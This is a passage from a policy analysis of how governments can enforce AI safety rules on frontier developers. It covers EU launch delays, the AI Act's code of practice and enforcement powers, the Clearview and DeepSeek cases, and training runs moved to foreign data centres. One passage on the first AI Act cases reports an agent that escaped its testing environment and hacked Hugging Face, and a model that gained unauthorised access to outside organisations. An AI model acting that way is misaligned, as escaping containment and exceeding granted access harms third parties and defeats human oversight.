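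| Safety features for models above a compute threshold | About 20% | Little public demand for such a rule; developers could offer California a less-trained version |
| Risk-based rules like the EU's | About 80% | The reasons given by Siegmann and Anderljung; European and Californian rules would reinforce each other |

These are one person's judgements from before the release of ChatGPT, and the low estimate now looks the least accurate. Josephson spent about an hour searching for public discussion of regulating models by size and found nothing serious, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use training computation to define the models they cover.

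The other reason for the low estimate is that developers save snapshots of a model during training. A company could sell California a snapshot from before the run crossed the threshold and sell the finished model everywhere else. This would cost the company little, but Californian customers would get a visibly worse product. Josephson also assumes that the rule would cover any model entering California, because developers would respond to a rule on models *trained* there by moving the work to data centres in Nevada or Oregon.

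### Where a model can be divided

Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "fork" for the point at which a company splits its product into two versions. The earlier the fork, the more the split costs. Tesla forked late when it used a software update to limit Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An AI developer can also fork late by adding a notice to a chatbot, filtering its answers or switching off image generation for users in one region. Further fine-tuning of a finished model costs more but is still manageable. A requirement that can be met only with different training data or a different training method forces an early fork, and the developer must pay for a second training run.

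Developers train a model once and sell it everywhere, and few would pay for a second frontier training run to satisfy one market. A condition on training therefore affects every user of the model if the developer accepts it. Suppose a regulator admits only models whose developers paused training at set points to test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that wants to sell there has to pause its only run, and customers in countries with no AI law get the same model. However, the regulator must announce the condition before the run begins, because a developer can't add pauses to a finished run.

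A condition on release is much easier to limit to one market, because the developer can launch everywhere else on the first day and add the regulated market once its regulator approves. A proof requirement may or may not be limited in this way, depending on the evidence. If the evidence comes from tests of a filter, the developer can change the filter for one region, but the developmental evidence that Wasil and colleagues describe concerns the single training run that produced the model for every market.

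A condition on training therefore has the widest reach, but it also gives the developer the strongest reason to refuse, because the developer would bear the cost across its whole business in return for access to one market.

### When leaving is cheaper

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and a profit margin of 30%, so its profit is $6 billion. It earns 15% of that profit in the regulated market and releases one major model a year.

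| Outcome | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the market | 15% of $6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Preparing the safety evidence | Assumed | $50 million |
| Three-month delay in that market only | A quarter of $0.9 billion | $225 million |
| Three-month delay worldwide | A quarter of $6 billion | $1.5 billion |

The developer should prepare the evidence and accept the regional delay, which together cost $275 million, less than a third of the cost of leaving. If the condition delays the launch worldwide, the developer would lose $1.5 billion by staying, in order to protect $0.9 billion, so it leaves.

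Whatever its revenue and margin, a developer will accept a worldwide delay rather than leave a market if the delay, as a fraction of the year, is smaller than the market's share of its profit. The regulator of a market with a 15% share can therefore impose a worldwide delay of up to about 55 days, while a 3% share allows about 11 days. A delay confined to the regulated market justifies leaving only if it lasts the whole year. Even a small market's regulator can require paperwork costing $50 million, because complying is worthwhile if the market provides more than about 0.8% of the developer's profit.

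The calculation assumes that the developer earns nothing while it waits, but in practice it would keep selling last year's model. If a three-month delay cost it less than 60% of the quarter's profit, it would do better to accept the delay than to leave. Being able to sell the old model also weakens the regulator's position, because instead of leaving altogether, the developer can withhold the new model from the strict market, keep selling the old one there, and lose much less than $0.9 billion.

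The example also leaves out competitors. If the developer leaves the market, it loses its customers there, perhaps permanently, to a competitor that complies, and if it delays its launch worldwide, competitors that ignore the condition can take customers everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a few dominant companies may find it easier to settle on the same response, and if all of them comply, none falls behind. Shared compliance would make a training condition far more tolerable, but only if every serious competitor wants to sell in the regulated market.

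Concern for their reputation mostly gives developers a reason to comply. Customers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality, and campaigners have criticised Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. A developer that left a market rather than show that its model was safe might have to explain why to customers elsewhere. Investors could object to losing 15% of revenue, particularly in a market they expected to grow, but they could also object to a late launch. A developer might even refuse a condition it could easily afford, for fear that other countries would copy it.

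### Models that reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest record of what companies actually do. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Nine others had causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support.

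The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, although the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period. These findings don't show how developers would respond to a demand for proof of safety. The evidence for what caused the delays also comes from public sources, and a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for delays.

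Still, the pattern fits the calculation fairly well. Most releases reached Europe on time, and when companies held something back, they usually withheld a particular product. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model in the world, Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, but European developers could build on the model from the first day.

Meta withheld the most, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2 and later Llama 4 barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using their multimodal models, though Europeans could still use products that others built on them. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Llama 4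 came out everywhere except Europe and that Meta's chatbots had arrived there 18 months after their American launch.

Britain has almost the same data protection law as the EU, yet British users faced fewer delays. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal (2025) blames the way the EU implements its law, contrasting British authorities' quick decision that Meta could train its AI on users' data with the contradictory interpretations among EU members. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would begin doing so in the EU too. A developer can plan for a strict test with a fixed deadline much more easily than for a decision that may never come. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would face the same problem on a larger scale.

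These cases also count somewhat against Josephson's 80% estimate for rules on training data. European law restricts the use of such data, and companies sometimes responded by keeping a model out of Europe instead of changing it for everyone. Josephson's hypothetical rule would be harder to avoid in principle, since it would apply to any model trained on Californians' data, wherever the company sold it. But California would struggle to enforce the rule against a company that did no business there.

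Other companies' delays had various endings:

- Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reached Europe nine months late, according to TechRepublic, and at first appeared in only eight EU countries.
- OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU. Fortune (2025) described Europeans using virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to get around such blocks. OpenAI opened Sora to the EU at the end of February 2025.
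- Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to the EU in spring 2025 after a first delay, then withheld its new Siri AI from European iPhones and iPads in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports that Apple gave no date and blamed regulators for rejecting all its proposals under the Digital Markets Act, which is competition law and has nothing to do with proving a model safe.

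Delays became less common. GovAI found that no model released publicly in the first five months of 2026 reached the EU or the UK late, although developers gave several other models only to selected organisations. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported another delay in September. Such delays may have causes other than European law. After American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, GovAI suggested that US national security concerns might now be the greater barrier to European access.

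Withholding a product also puts pressure on the regulator. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is considering the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to make data rules more workable for AI development. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. A regulator whose jurisdiction makes up 15% of the market has some power over developers, but it also faces some pressure from voters and businesses who see Americans using a better model.

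### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows developers' attitudes to safety duties more directly. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and sets out how to manage severe risks. It does not require developers to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it.

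Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers. Two weeks later, about 26 companies were in the first group to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet, 2025).

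By August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so safety was evidently not its main objection. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still not on the list.

A company that does not sign the code can still sell in Europe, but it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can demonstrate compliance more easily, and officials concentrate on checking whether they follow the code. Signing therefore required little of companies that already had safety frameworks, and refusing had few consequences for Meta in the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission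 gained the power to restrict access to a model only on 2 August 2026.

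## Enforcing a rule against a developer with no local presence

An order to keep a model off the European market has no effect until somebody obeys it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have offices in Europe, where officials can deliver documents and courts can seize money. A laboratory in Hangzhou that serves Europeans over the internet may have no offices or assets in Europe.

The EU's new powers over general-purpose models are the best current test of how well a regulator can enforce its rules against a developer with no local presence. Developers must document their models and manage risks, but they do not have to prove safety before release, so the Commission has to find and prove any breach itself.

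### Reaching the developer and its files

To open a case, a regulator needs to know whom to contact and where. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent its questions for DeepSeek to two companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), South Korea's privacy regulator emailed its questions because DeepSeek had no registered representative there. A model can also reach users through another company's product. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports regulators' concern that companies use open-source software without realising that it relies on Chinese AI.

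The AI Act gives regulators a local contact by requiring a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid the requirement by making a frontier model free and open-source.

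An absent developer can ignore the duty to appoint a representative, just as it can ignore its other duties. Friedl, in a commentary for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that failing to appoint one can lead to a fine or a restriction on the model. Friedl also argues that regulators can fine the representative, but the penalty clause he cites concerns representatives for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, the Commission can fine only providers. The representative can therefore receive the Commission's letters and keep documents on file, but the Commission cannot collect the developer's fine from it.

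Next, the Commission asks for information. It sends and receives documents digitally, so it does not need a Chinese bailiff to deliver a request. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by Stan, points out that the Commission can fine a company separately for refusing a request, answering misleadingly or blocking an evaluation. If the Commission cannot collect from the company, however, this only adds a second unpaid fine.

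The Commission can also demand access to the model under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. This access can cover source code, weights and the servers that host the model, up to everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. If the developer refuses, officials can still question the public chatbot and download the weights if they have been published, but they cannot get the training records or see models that the company uses only internally.

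Even willing companies have been slow to share. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to Stan. In March an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. The AI Office is also small for the job, with 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

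### Orders, fines and debts

Once the Commission has evidence of a breach, it can require the provider to correct the breach or reduce the risk. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In an emergency it can act before opening formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows an interim order that keeps a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears, on a first look, to have broken the Act.

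All these orders go to the provider. The Act's chapter on models gives the Commission no power to order an internet company to block a model. The main sanction for a provider that disobeys is a fine, so enforcing a restriction against a company with nothing in Europe depends on whether the fine can be collected.

The Commission may have another way to act against a chatbot, which the Act treats as a system. The Act applies the EU's general law on product safety to AI systems, and that law lets authorities require online intermediaries to restrict access to a website when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but it would have to show a serious risk, perhaps without any documents from the developer.

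The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

Some companies would pay a fine even if nobody could force them to, because leaving the market would cost them more. The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in total revenue and $0.9 billion in annual profit from the regulated market would face a fine of up to $600 million, which is less than one year's profit from that market. At the same 30% profit margin, the maximum fine equals a year's profit from a market that provides 10% of a company's revenue. A start-up that earns €1 million a year in Europe would do better to leave than to pay a €15 million fine.

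If the developer does not pay the fine, the Commission can enforce it through the courts of any member state. Those courts can seize the developer's European bank accounts and property, as well as money that European customers owe it. The Commission has little hope of collecting the fine outside the EU. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, and the model statute that most US states use for foreign money judgments excludes fines. A Chinese court would have little reason to enforce the fine either.

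The debt can still be awkward for a company that hopes to open a European office. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Commission then has another five years to collect the fine, which it can also extend by taking steps to enforce payment.

The developer's home government may also intervene. Stan reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after Brussels fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act.

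### The first cases under the AI Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, and developers of the most advanced models got extra questions. Mätzler, whose company sells representative services and so benefits from strict enforcement, writes that the Office now expects developers to have appointed a representative and prepared their documents.

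*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. One agent had escaped its testing environment during the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

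Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Act would not cover the conduct, whether or not the developer had an office in Brussels.

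In late November, the Commission was still asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. No fine or market restriction had become public by early December.

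Both companies have European offices and customers, so their cases will show little about an absent developer. Chinese developers are a better test, but there is almost no public evidence about them. According to Constantin's account of a speech by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, the requests went to providers "around the world". The Commission has not said whether any recipients were Chinese, and it is not publicly known whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot has appointed a representative under the AI Act. No proceeding against a Chinese developer under the Act is publicly known.

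Timing may explain part of this. Wilson Sonsini notes that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, which covers DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. The Commission also prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which require a company that is willing to talk.

### Clearview AI

Privacy regulators have had years to try enforcing rules against companies with no local presence, which the AI Office is only beginning to do. Clearview AI, an American company with no office in Europe, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that police can use to identify people. Several authorities found that it was using Europeans' biometric data illegally and ordered it to stop and delete the data.

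| Authority | Date | Fine | Outcome by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | No reported payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No reported payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first order | No reported payment |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations | No reported payment; Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

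The four EU authorities imposed a total of €95.7 million on Clearview, excluding the additional Dutch penalties. None had announced collecting any of it by late 2025. Clearview responded to the Dutch decision that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that European privacy law did not apply to it.

Clearview contested jurisdiction in court only in Britain. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the British fine. The judges accepted that Clearview's service was connected with monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, which can bring a foreign company within the law. But its customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal held that the law did not extend to the activities of foreign states. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision and found for the regulator on jurisdiction, ruling that a private company could not rely on its customers'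 status as foreign governments to avoid the law. It sent the case back for a decision on the remaining issues, and more than three years after imposing the fine, the regulator had not collected any of it.

An American lawsuit against Clearview got further than European enforcement did. People whose faces were in the company's database sued under an Illinois privacy law, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement giving them a 23% stake in Clearview, worth roughly $52 million. The lawsuit got further because the court had power over the company and its shares, not because the Illinois law was stricter than Europe's.

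The Dutch authority also began to examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. Managers can be arrested when they travel, and American prosecutors have used that threat against the heads of offshore crypto exchanges. But pursuing managers personally is a drastic response to a late safety report, and would be hard to justify unless they had knowingly allowed serious violations.

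### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone but that Italians could still use the website. On 30 January, it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

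A year later the ban remained in force, according to Christakis and Raj. DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy for Europe, but only after the ban and the inquiries that followed in other countries. By their account, the Garante had imposed no fine, so it had no debt to collect.

A narrower order in Greece worked better. On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority told DeepSeek to appoint a representative under EU privacy law, and a week later the company appointed Prighter, a Vienna firm founded by Mätzler. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators get faster results from demands that a company either meets or doesn't. They may be right, but appointing a representative costs little and commits the company to little. The appointment did not settle DeepSeek's dispute with Berlin's regulator, which had asked the company on 6 May to remove its app or comply with the rules on sending data to China.

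In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy law when it launched. It suspended new downloads on 15 February at the regulator's request and had a local representative by the end of that month. It then let users keep their prompts out of training, added an age check and stopped sending prompts to another Chinese company. New downloads resumed on 28 April.

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations:

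- The Korean regulator had a record of tough enforcement, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.
- Korean privacy law, as strengthened in 2025, makes a foreign company with a Korean unit name that unit as its representative. EU law lets it hire an outside firm.
- South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country.

One company's dealings with two jurisdictions are too little evidence to tell which of these factors mattered most. The second is the weakest, because DeepSeek had no Korean office when the inquiry began and had already agreed to cooperate before the rule became stricter. The regulators also asked for different things at first, as South Korea proposed a pause that ended when DeepSeek made specific changes, whereas Italy imposed a ban within two days. DeepSeek was a start-up with reportedly fewer than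 200 employees, so some of its silence in Europe may have been due to disorganisation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a representative requirement separate from the one in privacy law. An AI company without a Korean address that passes any of several size thresholds, such as a million average daily users in the country, must appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to the science ministry. The representative submits the results of the company's safety measures, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. This gives the ministry somebody to question, but the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. A large developer might appoint one to protect its reputation or its Korean sales, but the fine would not persuade it to.

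The European measures did little to slow DeepSeek elsewhere. Christakis and Raj, citing the American testing body CAISI, report that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose 960% in the nine months after R1 appeared. Its share of the Western market stayed low, which they attribute partly to regulation. But Westerners had good alternatives, including ChatGPT, and might have ignored DeepSeek anyway.

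### Going through other companies

A regulator that cannot reach a developer can turn to the companies that connect the developer to its users. In June 2025, after DeepSeek failed to act on its request, a Berlin regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The notices did not bind the two companies, which left the app in their German stores.

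The American law on TikTok shows how a binding duty on intermediaries can block an app. Congress made it illegal from 19 January 2025 for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok while it stayed under Chinese control, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Apple and Google removed the app, and it briefly went offline across the country. The intermediaries obeyed because they had far more to lose than TikTok's business was worth to them. The government then promised not to enforce the law, and the app returned to the stores in February.

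Berlin's regulator was also asking Apple and Google to decide a difficult legal question, and Christakis thinks it may have relied on the wrong part of EU privacy law. An affirmative safety requirement would make the intermediary's task much simpler if a regulator published a list of approved models, because an app store could check the list without reading a safety case or judging whether a developer had assessed its risks properly. A disclosure law could also support a list, but only of developers that had filed the required documents.

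Each kind of intermediary has its own gap:

- **App stores** can remove an app, but people can still open the service in a browser. DeepSeek also comes preloaded on some Chinese phones.
- **Cloud hosts** can shut down a service that runs on their machines. This helps if the host has a local office, but DeepSeek stored its users' data on servers in China.
- **Payment firms** can cut off a developer's income. A 2006 American law told them to block payments to illegal gambling sites, and PartyGaming, a large operator in Gibraltar, stopped taking American bets. Its rival PokerStars continued until prosecutors seized its web address in 2011. A free chatbot has no payments to block.
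- **Business customers** have local assets and usually obey the law. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview, a much easier target than Clearview itself.

Governments can also order their own staff not to use a developer's products. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 and the Czech Republic barred its public administration from using it in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Both governments acted over fears about security and espionage, and neither ban required anything from the developer. The Pentagon took a few days to block the service on its network, and some employees used the chatbot in the meantime.

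All these measures work best against a hosted service, where the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and every user must connect to it. An internet provider can block the connection. Some people will get around the block with a virtual private network, but most businesses won't. The developer can also change or withdraw the model for everyone at once.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a regulator may have no connection left to block. It can still act against a bank or hospital that runs the model, or a cloud company that offers it to customers, as Microsoft and Amazon did with DeepSeek's R1 within days of its release. It can do little more than advise individuals who have a copy on a home computer. In February 2025, Luxembourg's privacy regulator told people to avoid installing DeepSeek's model files.

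## Training in foreign data centres

Blocking a foreign chatbot does not affect how its developer trains it. If a country required developers to prove that a training run was safe before starting it, a developer could run the computation in another country while keeping its offices, staff and customers where they were. No major AI country has such a requirement in force, so there is no record of companies moving training abroad to avoid one. Chinese companies have moved training abroad because advanced chips are scarce at home, and their experience shows how practical the move is.

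### What a training run needs

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Fifty thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips that became standard in 2023, would take about two months to do that much computation at 40% of their peak speed. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 70 megawatts (MW), more power than 50,000 American homes use on average. Some recent models have needed several times as much computation.

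A developer that wants to train a model abroad can build a data centre or rent one. Elon Musk's xAI got its first Memphis cluster running in 122 days in 2024, but it used an empty factory that was already there. A new campus usually takes longer because it needs land, buildings and a large grid connection. Renting is much faster if another company has tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare, but few outside the United States and China do.

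Model and data files are easier to move than the hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a ten-gigabit connection can send it to the developer's home country in under half an hour. Training data can be much larger, especially if it includes video. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model on rented servers there.

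Model weights are hard to protect in a foreign data centre. A developer can encrypt them while sending and storing them, but the chips have to work on the decrypted weights. Newer chips can shield the weights from the rest of the server, but the developer still has to trust a facility that someone else may own, guard and repair. A company that trains abroad to avoid a safety rule could therefore make its model more likely to be stolen.

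The host government has to approve the site and its power supply, and it can later withdraw its approval, tax the site or seize the chips. It may also want to stay on good terms with the country that supplies the chips. A developer that moves a training run abroad therefore exchanges one government's control for another's, and if the run uses American chips, the developer usually needs the US government's consent too.

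### What must move for a rule to lose its hold

A training-stage rule that covers only computation inside the country stops applying when a developer trains its model abroad. The researchers can stay, because they can start, monitor and fix the training run over a network. Moving only the computation is the cheapest kind of relocation, and a legislature that attaches its safety requirement to data centres encourages it.

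A rule that applies to directing or carrying out development within a jurisdiction is harder to escape than one that applies only to training there, because a lab would have to move its researchers as well as its training. New York's scope clause works somewhat like this. A lab that rented chips in Abu Dhabi but kept its engineers in Manhattan would probably still be subject to the law.

A rule tied to a company's nationality still applies if the company moves both its chips and its researchers abroad. International law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, and the United States has long banned American companies from bribing foreign officials. A legislature could likewise forbid any company headquartered in the country to start a large training run anywhere in the world without an approved safety case. The developer could escape the rule only by moving its headquarters and control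 of the business to another country, a far bigger step with costs that have little to do with data centres.

A rule based on a developer's nationality would have to specify how it treats subsidiaries. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, which has contracted for computing power in Southeast Asia, would be Singaporean under a law based on place of registration but Chinese under one based on ownership. If the rule ignored ownership, a developer could avoid it by registering a new company abroad and having that company sign the contract for the chips.

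Rules based on a developer's nationality are useful mainly to the few countries that have frontier developers. Other countries can apply the requirement when a model is sold in their market. A developer that wants to sell there can't avoid the requirement by training abroad, because it must produce the same evidence wherever it trained the model. The requirement doesn't apply if the developer keeps the model for internal use or sells it only in other countries.

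Evidence about a training run is harder to check when the run takes place abroad. Inspectors cannot enter the data centre without the host country's consent, so they depend on logs and test results supplied by the developer. If the developer is still headquartered in its home country, a court there can order it to hand over its records, as American courts can under the CLOUD Act. The court has no such power over the data centre's foreign owner, which may hold the only record of how much electricity the chips used.

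### Announced and operating capacity

Most AI training runs on chips called GPUs. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025 and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). All other countries together therefore had about a tenth, and much of that was serving customers or split among sites too small for a frontier training run.

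Announced projects in the Gulf and Southeast Asia would change this considerably. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, that include the two Malaysian projects below.

| Site | Owner or provider | Capacity | Intended user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, an Emirati AI company | 1,000 MW, within a planned 5,000 MW campus | OpenAI and others | Announced May 2025; first 200 MW due in 2026 |
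| Microsoft data centres, United Arab Emirates | Microsoft | Chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s | Microsoft's cloud customers | Operating by November 2025 |
| Humain site, Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned AI company | 500 MW | xAI | Announced November 2025 |
| YTL site, Malaysia | YTL DC South | 96 MW | Megaspeed and its customers | Seven-year agreement recorded May 2025; not known to be operating |
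| Computility site, Malaysia | Computility Technology | 100 MW | Megaspeed and its customers | Proposed August 2025 for delivery in 2026; not known to be operating |

Microsoft's 21,500 A100s are the smallest entry and the only one clearly operating. In raw speed, they equal fewer than 7,000 H100s, which would need more than a year for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft said it used them to offer models to customers, so they were not sitting idle, available to a developer that wanted to train there.

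The supply of chips limits the Gulf projects at least as much as construction does. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about two kilowatts a chip, 35,000 chips would draw about 70 MW, a small fraction of what either company has planned. But GB300s are more than twice as fast as H100s, and 35,000 of them could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, so even a site far smaller than announced can be big enough to matter for a safety law.

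### Chinese companies that train abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which are licensing rules on sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. For years these controls dealt mainly with where the chips went, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia and use it from Beijing.

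Many Chinese companies have trained AI models in foreign data centres. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, usually in data centres leased from non-Chinese owners. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China. Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so companies had to do any customisation that used local customers' data in China. A developer that moved its main training run abroad to avoid a safety rule could likewise have to do some of the later work at home.

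Renting chips abroad was often lawful and is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, whereas smuggling them into China breaks the restriction. Gomes describes a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Renting and smuggling are easily confused in the case of Megaspeed.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed's records list $13.3 billion in contracts and other transactions in 2024 and 2025 for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts from export to China, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation. The total is inflated because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. The most prominent customer is Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable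 deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for 1,055 computing systems, under an agreement that runs until March 2028.

Some of Megaspeed's purchases closely match Apex's contracts. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips, and Apex had an agreement involving 2,248 computing modules. Speedmatrix also ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million. If these are Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks, each capable of about 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, they would provide 44,820 petaflops in total. A $1.1 billion supplementary agreement, listed among the Alibaba deals, adds exactly that much capacity. The match suggests that Megaspeed ordered the machines with Apex in mind.

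The records do not show who used the chips or whether they ever arrived, and they do not show any hardware reaching China. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had filled, whether anyone had obtained the necessary US licences, or whether Chinese companies had used the chips remotely.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal.

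The $804 million order is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The supplier was Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. A customer that a chip maker refuses to supply can evidently still place orders with another company that buys the chips. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

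The affair drew wide attention in November 2026 and led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign, though he returned 11 days later. On 23 November the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, which means that anyone sending them items covered by US export rules needs a licence that officials will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. Bot Mutiny had found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed by 24 November.

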